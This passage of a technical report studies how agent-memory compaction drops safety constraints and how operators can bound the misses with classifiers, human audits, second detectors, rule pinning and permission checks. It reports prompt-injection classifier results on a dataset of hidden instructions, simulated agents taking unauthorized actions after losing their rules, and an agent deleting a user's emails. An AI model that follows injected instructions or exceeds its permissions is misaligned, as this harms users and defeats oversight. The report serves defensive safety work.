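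Labelling mistakes can make the threshold too low or too high. If people label harmless items as constraints, the low scores of those items pull the threshold down and cause unneeded flags. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) offers a correction for this excess caution. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If labellers overlook constraints phrased as facts, the sample will contain too few of the rules that classifiers tend to miss, and the threshold will be too high.

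### Limiting the average miss rate

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels because it makes a weaker promise. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate phones, to decide which actions an agent may take without asking. For constraints, the software would use the highest threshold that satisfies this condition, where m is the number of misses in a sample of n constraints:

**(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

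With no misses, conformal risk control needs at least 19 constraints for a limit of 5% and 99 for a limit of 1%. With 246 constraints and a limit of 5%, it allows the threshold to miss up to 11, compared with six under the Neyman–Pearson method. It also assumes that future constraints are exchangeable with those in the sample.

The limit applies to the average over many possible samples. Uddin and colleagues note that such a limit allows frequent violations in individual deployments. If each operator sets a threshold using 19 constraints and misses none of them, up to 38% of operators will have a true miss rate above 5%, because 0.95¹⁹ is 0.38. About 14% could have a rate above 10%.

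The guarantee also depends on which items the average includes. *CORA* describes a setting of 0.01 as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But its formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes, including those the software blocks. If it blocks half of them, up to 2% of the actions that go ahead could be harmful. Similarly, if 12.3% of the items in a memory are constraints and missed constraints make up 1% of all items, the miss rate is about 8%. Limiting the miss rate itself requires a sample that contains only constraints.

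### Results from safety classifiers

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) set limits on the share of attacks that a safety classifier misses. Their classifiers are ordinary language models prompted to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. They give no score, so there is no threshold to lower, and the researchers changed the prompt instead.

The simpler of the two procedures writes 20 prompts and tests them all on attacks set aside for testing. It keeps the prompts shown with enough confidence to have a miss rate below the limit, then picks the one that lets through the largest amount of harmless text. The second procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to the test results, but limits how much it learns from the test attacks so that the guarantee stays valid.

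The table shows results for gpt-5.4-mini on BIPIA, a dataset of documents with hidden instructions for the model. GEPA is an existing method that improves prompts without limiting misses. CRISP checked its prompts on 903 attacks, with 90% confidence.

| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless documents allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 40% | 95% |
| CRISP, limit of 30% | 18% | 89% |
| CRISP, limit of 20% | 14% | 85% |
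| CRISP, limit of 10% | 1% | 78% |

At the strictest threshold, the classifier wrongly blocked 22% of harmless documents. A memory classifier with that false positive rate would flag more than the 15% that the example memory can hold.

The simpler procedure found no acceptable prompt in four of 12 settings, three of them with the 10% limit. This was partly because the samples were small. One dataset had only 149 attacks for checking, and testing 20 prompts required a stricter standard for each. Under the published formula, a prompt qualified for the 10% limit only if it missed at most five of the 149 attacks (3.4%). CRISP found an acceptable prompt in every setting.

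The guarantees held on new data from the same source. Jawad and colleagues split BIPIA in 50 ways and ran CRISP on each split, using GPT-4o mini and a 20% limit on the miss rate. CRISP found an acceptable prompt in 49 runs, and none of these prompts exceeded the limit on the test data. Their average miss rate was 9%, so the procedure was stricter than necessary.

Jawad and colleagues warn that a new mix of attacks or a change in the underlying model can invalidate the guarantee. An operator who had set a threshold for SafetyMargin would need to rescore the labelled constraints after every update to gpt-5.4-mini and would need new labels if the agent began to store a different kind of rule.

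## Human audits: which items to read, and what a clean result proves

Besides abstention and a lower threshold, Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest "a one-time human audit of the flagged constraints". In an audit, people label a chosen set of items, either to find errors or to put an upper limit on their number. Reading the flagged items neither finds the items the classifier missed nor limits how many there can be.

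A person who reads all 148 flagged items in the example memory will find the 34 harmless ones but none of the nine missed constraints, which are among the 852 unflagged items.

### Why flagged items cannot limit the number of misses

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no procedure can limit the number of misses if its only labels come from flagged items. They write about searches that select documents for review, but the proof applies to any classifier. It compares two situations in which the memory contains the same text and the classifier flags the same 148 items:

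1. None of the 852 unflagged items is a constraint.
2. All 852 unflagged items are constraints.

An auditor who reads only the flagged items gets the same 148 labels whether all of the unflagged items are constraints or none are. Any upper limit on misses calculated from those labels must therefore be the same in both situations. The limit has to be 852 to be correct when every unflagged item is a constraint, so it is also 852 when there are no misses. The operator already knew that 852 items were unflagged, and so learns nothing about the number of misses from the audit.

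An operator can estimate how many constraints were missed by making an assumption that rules out the absurd case in which every unflagged item is a constraint. For example, if a recall of 0.93, measured elsewhere, also holds for this memory, 114 flagged constraints imply about nine misses. A doctor reading the flagged list might also notice that a penicillin allergy is missing. This check relies on what the doctor knows from elsewhere, so it covers only the rules that the doctor remembers.

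### What reading the flagged items is good for

An audit of flagged items can still raise recall indirectly. Releasing the 34 harmless items to the soft lane frees 34 places in the hard lane, which the operator can fill by lowering the threshold. The table applies this to the invented scores from the threshold example, where the budget has room for 500 items and procedures take up 287 of those places.

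| Threshold | Flagged items to read | Constraints among them | Places filled without an audit | Places filled after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 148 | 114 | 435 | 401 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 119 | 456 | 406 |
| 0.02 | 213 | 121 | 500 | 408 |
| 0.01 | 283 | 122 | 570 (UNSAFE) | 409 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the hard lane is too large for the budget until people read 283 items and release the harmless ones. It then fits with 91 places to spare, and recall is 99% instead of 93%. At that point, the amount of reading limits the threshold more than the budget does. All of the gain in recall comes from the lower threshold, so it disappears if the missed constraints score close to zero.

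The auditor can also create new misses. An auditor who wrongly releases 5% of the 114 constraints sends about six of them to the soft lane, two thirds as many as the classifier missed. Keeping a harmless item takes up only one place, so an operator could require two people to agree before releasing anything.

### Sampling the unflagged pool

To put an upper bound on the number of misses, people have to read a random sample of the items the classifier didn't flag. Lawyers use the same method, called elusion sampling, to estimate how many relevant documents a search has missed.

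Suppose a share η of the unflagged items are constraints. The chance that n independent random draws contain none of them is (1 − η)ⁿ. If the sample is clean, the auditor can rule out every value of η for which a clean sample would have been very unlikely. With α as the accepted risk of being wrong, the remaining values satisfy:

**η ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)**

If 300 draws turn up no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.99%, with a 5% risk of error. In a pool of 852 items, that allows at most eight misses.

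The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same item twice. In practice nobody reads an item twice, and each item read leaves fewer places where a constraint could be. If the pool has N₀ items and m of them are constraints, the chance that a sample of n different items contains none is:

**C(N₀ − m, n) / C(N₀, n)**

Here, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 300 of 852 items read, the chance of a clean sample is 7.3% if there are six misses among the 852 and 4.7% if there are seven. A clean sample therefore rules out seven or more misses at 95% confidence, but not six.

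The example memory has nine misses. Reading 300 items finds 3.2 of them on average, and the chance of finding none is about 2%. If the auditor finds three, the same method gives an upper limit of 19 misses in the pool, including those three. The auditor can move the three into the hard lane by hand, which leaves at most 16. The audit will probably rescue a few rules this way, but its limit will be much weaker than a clean sample would have given.

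The operator can improve the audit by leaving out the procedures, which stay word for word in the hard lane, and sampling only the 565 items in the soft lane. In this example, those items include all nine misses. Reading 300 of the items finds 4.8 misses on average, and a sample with no misses puts an upper limit of three on the number in the soft lane.

Auditors can also read more of the items that are most likely to be constraints. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow this if the operator divides the pool into groups beforehand and calculates a limit for each group. In the earlier abstention example, the classifier was uncertain about 40 unflagged items, which included four of the nine misses. Reading all 40 and a random 260 of the other 812 finds 5.6 misses on average, compared with 3.2 for a simple random sample of 300. But if the 260 are clean, up to seven misses could remain among the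 812, which is a slightly weaker limit than a clean simple random sample would give. Auditors still have to sample the low-scoring items, because an unsampled group could consist entirely of constraints.

### From missed items to recall

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a larger case. A search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review and excludes the other 70,000. People read 300 of the excluded sentences and find none relevant. With an accepted risk of 2.5%, at most 853 of the excluded sentences are relevant, which is less than 1% of the whole collection. The limit would have been 1,287 if the sample had contained one relevant sentence, and 1,668 if it had contained two.

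A limit of 853 sounds strict, but recall also depends on how many relevant sentences the search found. To estimate this, people read 500 of the selected sentences, and 100 are relevant. With another 2.5% risk, the selected sentences include at least 4,983 relevant ones. Combining the two limits gives:

**recall ≥ 4,983 / (4,983 + 853) ≈ 85%**

The two risks add up to 5%, so the confidence in this result is 95%.

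If only ten of the 500 selected sentences had been relevant, the lower limit would have been about 290 instead of 4,983. The audit of the excluded sentences would have been just as clean, but recall could have been as low as about 25%.

The audit of flagged items is therefore also useful for bounding recall. In the example memory, a person who has read all 148 flagged items knows, without estimating, that 114 are constraints. A clean sample of 300 unflagged items would then support a recall of at least 114 / (114 + 6), or 95%. If the sample contained three misses, the lower limit would be 114 / (114 + 19), or about 86%.

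### How many items people must read

The table gives the smallest clean sample that supports each limit for the 852 unflagged items, at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that people have also read all the flagged items.

| Misses that could remain | Unflagged items to read | Recall supported |
|---|---|---|
| At most 8 | 241 | 93% |
| At most 6 | 296 | 95% |
| At most 4 | 384 | 97% |
| At most 2 | 538 | 98% |
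| At most 1 | 662 | 99% |
| None | 810 | 100% |

Ruling out even a single miss means reading 95% of the pool. The number of labels needed to rule out m or more misses is roughly proportional to N₀/m, so for a fixed m, a pool ten times as large takes about ten times as much reading.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no cleverer design can avoid this. Suppose an audit reads T items in a pool with no misses and passes it at least 90% of the time. Now replace m randomly chosen items with constraints. The chance that the audit reads any of them is at most mT/N₀. If it reads none, the auditor sees exactly what a clean pool would have shown and passes it. The chance of wrongly passing the pool is therefore at least 0.90 − mT/N₀. For this to be 5% or less, the audit must satisfy:

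**T ≥ 0.85 × N₀/m**

The result holds on average, even if the auditor chooses each item after seeing the previous labels and also reads every flagged item. To rule out seven or more misses among 852 items, an auditor must read at least 103. Simple random sampling requires reading 296, so a better design could reduce the number read by at most about two thirds.

Sampling a short configuration file is pointless because a person can read all of it. The median file in Zerhoudi and colleagues' collection is 1,201 bytes, or around 200 words, which takes about a minute to read. Reading the whole file removes sampling error, but the reader can still make mistakes.

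Reading the example's whole unflagged pool at ten seconds per item would take about two hours and 20 minutes. For a store with 70,000 unflagged items, it would take 194 hours. Showing that the larger store has at most eight missed items would still take a clean sample of almost 20,000 items, or 55 hours of reading. An operator of a store this large has time to check that the share of missed items is small, but seldom has time to show that only a handful remain.

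Operators with thousands of short files could sample across all of them. This would limit the average miss rate, but one agent's file could still lack protection for its most important rule.

### People overlook rare items

These calculations assume that an auditor recognizes every constraint in the sample. The kappa of 0.79 between one person and gpt-5.4-mini shows that the definition leaves room for disagreement, but it does not measure how many constraints a person overlooks.

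Constraints are also hard to spot in the unflagged pool, because they make up only about 1% of its items. Psychologists have found that people searching for something in an image miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

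*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could distinguish them from other objects just as well, but needed stronger evidence before reporting one. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average.

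Adding more readers does not always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority vote of seven students made the miss rate higher. If each reader has a chance p of recognizing a constraint and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three recognize it is:

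**p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

This is lower than p whenever p is below 0.5. An audit could instead protect an item if any reader calls it a constraint. Three independent readers who each miss 51.1% would all miss the same constraint 13% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because people tend to overlook the same items. The rule would also protect more harmless items, though that matters less than losing a constraint.

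None of these experiments asked people to judge sentences, and the effect on a memory audit could be the opposite. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include more doubtful cases in it. Auditors who did this would protect too many items instead of too few. However, the students in the blood-cell experiment also received no feedback during the main task and still missed half the cancerous cells. They knew the proportion in advance, so telling auditors that constraints are rare may be enough to make them overlook some.

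People seem to miss fewer of the items they are looking for when they see such items more often. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these known images were cancerous than when a fifth were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and adjusting the combined probabilities against the known answers improved the results further.

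*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from planted targets. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that contained a known T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real ones. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. When the students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted displays contained it.

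An operator could plant known constraints among the items that auditors read. These should include plain facts, such as allergies, which classifiers often miss, because auditors might improve only at finding commands if every planted item contained "never". Other remedies have a weaker record. According to Becker and colleagues, making people wait before answering did not remove the tendency to miss rare targets, and studies of adding a second reader have had conflicting results. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, so shorter sessions may be worth trying.

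Planted constraints also show how many real ones an auditor is likely to overlook. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If an auditor finds 59 out of 59 planted constraints, we can be 95% confident that they recognize at least 95% of similar constraints.

To correct the limit on misses for an imperfect auditor, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide it by the auditor's sensitivity, which is the chance of recognizing a true constraint. For 300 clean independent draws from the pool of 852, the limit is eight misses with a perfect auditor, ten at a sensitivity of 80% and 16 at 50%.

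The correction requires a minimum sensitivity for every constraint in the pool, not just a good average. If auditors always mistake a certain kind of fact for an ordinary belief, their sensitivity for that kind is zero, and even a very large sample cannot limit how many remain. This is a risk because the items a classifier misses may also be the ones people find hardest to recognize.

If auditors mislabel harmless unflagged items as constraints, the limit on misses only becomes more cautious. The same mistake among flagged items makes recall look better than it is, because it overstates how many constraints the classifier found. The recall limit therefore requires a further check of the flagged items' labels, such as having a second expert settle doubtful cases.

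### Labels that repair a classifier cannot certify it

Suppose an audit of 300 unflagged items finds three misses, all of them about allergies. The operator rewrites the classifier's prompt to recognize allergies and reruns the classifier on the same 300 items. It now flags all three, so no misses remain in the sample.

This result does not support the limit of six misses, because the operator changed the classifier in response to these items and they are no longer a random test of it. The other six missed constraints might concern spending limits or data storage, which the new prompt does not address. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore separate design labels, which people use to improve a classifier, from certification labels, which they use to test the finished version. Even learning that a classifier has failed reveals something about the test, so each new version needs a fresh sample.

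Moving the three items into the hard lane by hand is different, because it does not change the classifier or the rest of the pool. The original limit of 19 still applies, and three of those 19 are now safe.

Repeating the audit also raises the risk of a false pass. If each fresh audit has a 5% chance of passing a classifier that has too many misses, ten unsuccessful repairs give up to a 40% chance that at least one will pass. An operator can prevent this by dividing the 5% risk in advance among a fixed number of rounds. Allowing five rounds at 1% each would raise the clean sample needed for a limit of six misses from 296 items to 410.

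Operators can still choose among several classifiers or thresholds if they fix the list before seeing any certification labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with three versions of a search, which select 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection. Each version has a clean sample of 300, and the three audits share a total risk of 5%. The limits on missed relevant items are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection. An operator who can accept at most 1% would choose the 30% version, since it meets the target with less to review than the 38% version.

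### When to repeat an audit

The first audit should happen before the first compaction. In the earlier example, each round of compaction removes half of the missed constraints that are still in the soft lane. An auditor who reads the memory after several rounds may find few misses because the software has already deleted them.

A one-time audit also doesn't cover items that the agent stores later. If an agent adds 100 items a week, with the same share of constraints and the same recall as before, the classifier will miss about 0.9 constraints a week. After ten weeks, the memory will have gained about as many missed constraints as it had at the start. Reading the 85 or so new unflagged items each week would take about 14 minutes.

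Other changes can invalidate a result even if the memory stays the same:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier, prompt or underlying model | The classifier may leave different items unflagged | A fresh sample of the new unflagged pool |
| A higher threshold or a lower source weight | Some constraints may lose their flags | The items that lost their flags |
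| A new tool or task for the agent | Facts that were harmless may now prevent an unsafe action | Items related to the tool, then a fresh sample |
| A new source of documents or kind of rule | Recall may be lower on unfamiliar text | All unflagged items from that source, if there are few enough |
| An incident involving an unflagged rule | Auditors may have overlooked others like it | Similar items, then a fresh sample |

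Lowering the threshold does not require a new audit if nothing else changes. It can only remove items from the unflagged pool, so the old limit on the number of misses still holds.

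## Protections that do not depend on the same classifier

Abstention and lower thresholds rely on the classifier's scores, so they do little for a constraint that the classifier has confidently rejected. Such a constraint can still be kept if a second detector flags it, or if someone stores it outside the text that is compacted. If the constraint is lost, software outside the model can check the agent's actions before they take effect.

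### Adding a second detector

The simplest arrangement keeps an item word for word if either detector flags it, so a constraint loses protection only if both miss it. The share of constraints that both miss is the joint miss rate. If the detectors have miss rates m₁ and m₂ and their errors are independent, then:

**joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂**

If the errors overlap, the joint miss rate is higher. It can never exceed the smaller of m₁ and m₂, because every constraint that both detectors miss is also a miss for the better one. It reaches that limit when the better detector's misses are all among the other's. The general formula is:

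**joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))**

Here, φ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the example memory, the classifier misses nine of 123 constraints. A second detector that misses 10% would give these results:

| Overlap between the misses | Constraints that both miss |
|---|---|
| None beyond chance (φ = 0) | 0.9 |
| Moderate (φ = 0.43) | 5.0 |
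| Complete | 9 |

The middle row uses the median correlation between pairs of language models screening agents' actions, as reported in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026).

A second detector also adds false flags. According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the combined false-alarm rate lies between the larger of the individual rates and their sum. If the second detector also flagged 34 harmless items in the example, the total would be between 34 and 68. The memory has room for about 90 items at half length.

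### Rules that both detectors miss

Regex and language models both have trouble with safety rules phrased as facts. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' phrasing test, gpt-5.4-mini missed 19 of the 50 declarative rules and found every rule in the other three forms. Regex found none of the declarative rules, so adding it would have recovered nothing, and the joint miss rate would have been 19 in 200, or 9.5%. If regex had found every rule in the other forms, its own miss rate would have been 25%, and the expected joint miss rate would have been only 2.4% if the two methods' misses were independent.

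SafetyMargin and gpt-5.4-mini would make a better pair, even though SafetyMargin itself runs on gpt-5.4-mini. SafetyMargin missed five declarative rules and some non-declarative ones, but gpt-5.4-mini found all the non-declarative rules. Together they would have missed at most five of the 200 rules, for a recall of at least 97.5%, compared with 93% for SafetyMargin alone. Asking one model two different questions can evidently help more than adding a different kind of program. Zerhoudi and colleagues did not test this pair, and nobody has measured how many harmless items it would flag in a real memory.

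Regex was tested as a repair step for LLMLingua-2, a compression program that deletes individual tokens. After compression, the software put back any constraint that regex had detected.

| Length after compression | Rules kept by LLMLingua-2 | With regex re-insertion | Share of lost rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 55% | 83% | 62% |
| A quarter | 18% | 65% | 57% |
| A tenth | 2% | 60% | 59% |

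Elsewhere in the paper, LLMLingua-2 alone kept 21%, 8% and 1% of the rules. The paper does not explain the difference, which may come from different sets of configurations. The last column is close to regex's 60% recall on real configurations, as expected if re-insertion restores only the rules that regex recognizes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to declarative rules and conclude that software must label rules before compression. But regex would be no better at detecting an allergy if it ran earlier, so those rules need a better detector.

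### How often language models make the same mistakes

Yang used 1,119 proposed agent actions to test how often different checks miss the same ones. The checks should have blocked 560 of the actions. One check was a set of 174 regex rules, and the others were language models that judged each action.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
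| Regex rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two language models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The regex rules had an advantage on two of the three sets of actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and added rules after failures on another. On the third set, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, and their misses overlapped more with those of the language models. The language models' misses overlap with each other partly because some actions are hard for any model to judge. Yang estimates that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

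A detector's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to other detectors. Extra regex rules for cloud services reduced the regex miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but caught nothing that a group of three language models had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught two or three of the actions that each group of three models had missed.

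Other research also finds that language models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten models used as judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives:

**10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5**

The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The overlap can be even larger in other tasks, such as forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

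*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This figure doesn't show how often two classifiers would both miss a constraint, because it measures only how often models agree when both are wrong. Two classifiers that both miss a constraint always agree, since the only possible wrong answer is "not a constraint".

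A majority vote can also discard a correct answer that only a few models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. Software that protects an item after a single flag can use that one correct answer, but it will also act on every false flag.

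How often two models fail together depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the pair. An operator can measure how often two detectors miss the same constraints by running both on the same labelled set. As with a single classifier, showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1% takes 299 constraints with no joint misses.

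### Combining several safety signals

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, propose a broader version of the either-detector rule. Their software first extracts goals, decisions and constraints from a conversation as short records, each linked to its source text. It marks a record as safety-critical if any of these conditions holds:

- the source text matches a safety policy;
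- a safety classifier flags the source text;
- the extraction program labels the record as safety-related;
- the record's type is a safety boundary or a privacy constraint;
- a person has tagged the source text.

If the signals disagree, the software preserves the record and its source text. This avoids the main weakness of a majority vote, but the five signals are not independent. The extraction program probably supplies both the safety label and the record's type. More importantly, the software checks all five signals on records it has already extracted, so it cannot flag the penicillin allergy if it never created a record for it.

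Trukhina and Vashkelis acknowledge that no format can preserve what the extraction step misses. They recommend safety checks on the original text, the extracted records, the compressed version and a reconstruction from it. Only the check on the original text could find a rule that never became a record. They did not test the combined flag, so its recall is unknown.

### Storing rules outside the compacted text

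Storing a rule in the system message can protect it from compaction without any classifier. In Chen's comparison, which used three models and five house policies, compaction did no harm to rules in the system message because the software did not compact that message. The same rules lost much of their effect when they were stored anywhere else.

A rule's position in the conversation can also protect it. Chen tested four common compaction methods, and the only one with no violations always kept the oldest message, which contained the rule. That method would not protect a rule that the user added halfway through a task.

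The system message protects a rule only if the software keeps the whole message. Hou and Yang (2026), in *Control Under Compression*, shortened the system instructions of nine simulated agents and ran them on three models. With the full instructions, the agents completed 93.8% of tasks correctly. The table shows the results for four ways of shortening them:

| Method | Success at 75% of the original length | Success at 35% |
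|---|---|---|
| Keep whole sections | 92.4% | 47.0% |
| Extract and select individual obligations | 80.4% | 39.0% |
| Rewrite with a language model | 92.7% | 19.9% |
| Keep only the beginning | 55.4% | 16.6% |

Most failures involved incorrect tool calls or badly formatted output, so the figures do not measure the loss of safety rules separately. They do show that instructions in the system message are no better protected than other instructions once software starts to shorten them.

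Usually only the operator can write to the system message. Yue gave her instruction in the chat, so this protection would have helped only if she or the software had copied it into the system message.

### Pinning a rule

Chen's Constraint Pinning extends this protection to rules from other sources by restoring them after each compaction and checking that the shortened text still contains them. It eliminated violations in the main test. The pinned rules would take up less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Hostile content that an agent reads can also make a summary omit a rule, but pinned rules survived Chen's tests of this.

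Agents with a pinned rule still completed 99% of allowed actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary conversation. They again committed no violations in a separate test where the relevant rule was pinned among 15 unrelated ones. Chen suggests giving operators a separate, trusted channel for changing pinned rules, to stop forged operator messages from overriding them.

A person or a program must first identify the rule to pin. Each of Chen's sessions had one known rule, so they did not test how well software would identify rules in a real conversation. If a classifier chooses what to pin, any rule it misses will not be pinned.

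A person can avoid this problem by marking a rule when writing it. Software could also pin every message the user types, without classifying them by importance. Pinning every message would have preserved Yue's instruction, but it would take up more space in a long conversation and would not cover rules in documents or tool outputs.

### Checking actions before they take effect

A check at the moment of action can still prevent harm after a rule has disappeared from the agent's memory. The most reliable check is a permission that other software enforces. An agent asked only to suggest which emails to delete needs to read the inbox but not change it. With read-only access, Yue's agent could not have deleted her messages, whatever happened to its instructions.

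In simulations by Ying and colleagues, agents that had lost their rules took unauthorized actions in 55% of runs when the environment allowed it, and in none when it did not. The zero follows from the design, since the environment made those actions impossible. Permissions that block actions in this way work even if every classifier misses the rule. Agents also ignored a visible rule in 9.3% of runs where a forbidden action was possible, and permissions can stop that too.

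Permissions cover only what someone thought to restrict. Removing an agent's access to a production database is simple, but a medical agent may need to prescribe penicillin to some patients and not to others. A pharmacy system could block a dangerous prescription if it had its own record of the patient's allergies.

Where no permission fits, software can check the action against the original text. Suppose compaction has removed the line "Patient is allergic to penicillin", but the full record is still on disk. The check could work as follows:

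1. The agent proposes to prescribe amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.
2. The software pauses the action and searches the full record for relevant passages.
3. A language model compares the prescription with those passages.
4. It finds the allergy, and the software blocks the prescription.

If the software searches only the constraints that the classifier flagged, the second step will miss the allergy too, because the classifier labelled it a belief. Chen points out that many existing systems that enforce rules at the moment of action assume that the rule is still present.

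Searching all of the original text does not depend on the classifier, but it can also miss relevant constraints. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' retrieval test, a similarity search found 93% of the relevant flagged constraints in its first 50 results. Nobody has measured how many unflagged ones it would find.

Another option is to show the agent its original rules again before a risky action. When Ying and colleagues repeated 250 simulations with the rules visible throughout, unauthorized actions fell from 62% to 0%. This does not show that a reminder just before the action would work as well.

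A check that receives only the proposed action can enforce fewer rules. Yang's checks worked this way, so they could detect an attempt to delete a production database but not a purchase that exceeded a company's 100-dollar spending limit. In Chen's tests, compaction mainly weakened house policies like that limit, so checks without access to the original rules would miss many of the resulting violations.

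The classifier runs once per item, but the agent must wait for a check on every action. Zerhoudi and colleagues' timings for classifying a single item give a rough idea of the delay. Regex took less than a millisecond, gpt-5.4-mini took 0.67 seconds and Sonnet 4.6 took 3.5 seconds. Over 500 actions, these delays would add up to less than a second, about six minutes and about 29 minutes. Longer passages would take more time to read, and giving the checker 10,000 tokens of original text per action would use five million tokens over the same 500 actions. Operators can reduce both the delay and the token use by checking only actions that change something outside the agent's memory, such as sending, deleting or buying.

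Some checks refer an action to a person instead of deciding. One language model in Yang's test did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Five of the study's conclusions changed depending on whether these referrals counted as successes or misses. During an overnight task, a referral protects the user only if the software holds the action until someone answers.

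## Combining the mitigations: cost, remaining risk and what may be claimed

An operator can use several of these mitigations on the same memory, but their benefits overlap. A lower threshold and abstention mostly catch the same constraints, and people who read the whole memory would find those constraints anyway.

### One plan for the example memory

Suppose an operator lowers the threshold, lets the classifier abstain, and has people remove the false flags and then read everything else in the soft lane. Only the first three inputs below come from measurements.

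| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 123 of 1,000 items | Measured share |
| Procedures | 287 items | Measured share |
| Constraints missed at the start | 9 | Measured recall of 0.93, on test sentences |
| Harmless items flagged at the start | 34 | Assumed |
| Length of each item | 20 tokens | Assumed |
| Budget | 10,000 tokens, or 500 items | Assumed |
| Misses the classifier is unsure about | 4 of the 9 | Assumed |
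| Effect of lowering the threshold to 0.3 | Flags 3 of those 4, and 5 harmless items | Assumed |
| Effect of abstention alone | Protects all 4, and 36 harmless items, including those 5 | Assumed |
| Human readers | No mistakes, 10 seconds per item, $60 an hour | Assumed |
| Keeping 1,000 tokens word for word | $1 over 1,000 calls to the model | Assumed |

The other five misses score close to zero, so no usable threshold would recover them. The plan then gives these results:

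| Step | Misses left | Change in tokens kept word for word | Items read | Cost | Cost per miss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | | | | |
| Lower the threshold | 6 | +160 | 0 | $0.16 | $0.05 |
| Add abstention | 5 | +640 | 0 | $0.64 | $0.64 |
| Remove false flags | 5 | −1,400 | 188 | $29.93 | None recovered |
| Read the rest of the soft lane | 0 | +100 | 525 | $87.60 | $17.52 |
| **Whole plan** | **0** | **−500** | **713** | **$118.33** | **$13.15** |

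The reading takes about two hours. The hard lane ends up 500 tokens shorter, because the plan removes the 34 original false flags and adds only nine constraints.

Removing false flags costs about $31 in reading time and saves $1.40 in tokens, so it is worth doing only when the hard lane is short of room.

### How the steps affect one another

The lower threshold alone recovers three constraints, and abstention alone recovers four. Together they recover only four. Adding abstention to the lower threshold uses 32 more places in the hard lane to protect one more constraint, so an operator short of space should give up abstention first.

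If readers make no mistakes, reading the whole soft lane makes both automatic steps unnecessary in the end. At the original threshold, people would read 565 items and find all nine misses for about $94. The automatic steps still protect four constraints until the reading is finished, and they help if a reader overlooks something. They matter more when people can read only part of the memory:

| Use of 300 readings | Misses left on average |
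|---|---|
| Random soft-lane items, with no automatic steps | 4.2 |
| Random soft-lane items, after both automatic steps | 2.1 |
| All 188 flagged items and 112 soft-lane items, after both automatic steps | 3.9 |

Removing false flags can make room for another protection. Suppose a second detector finds two of the five confident misses and wrongly flags 26 harmless items. The hard lane already holds 475 items after the two automatic steps, so these 28 would take it over the budget of 500 and TypeCompact would return UNSAFE. If people first remove the 70 false flags, the hard lane holds 433 items with the 28 included.

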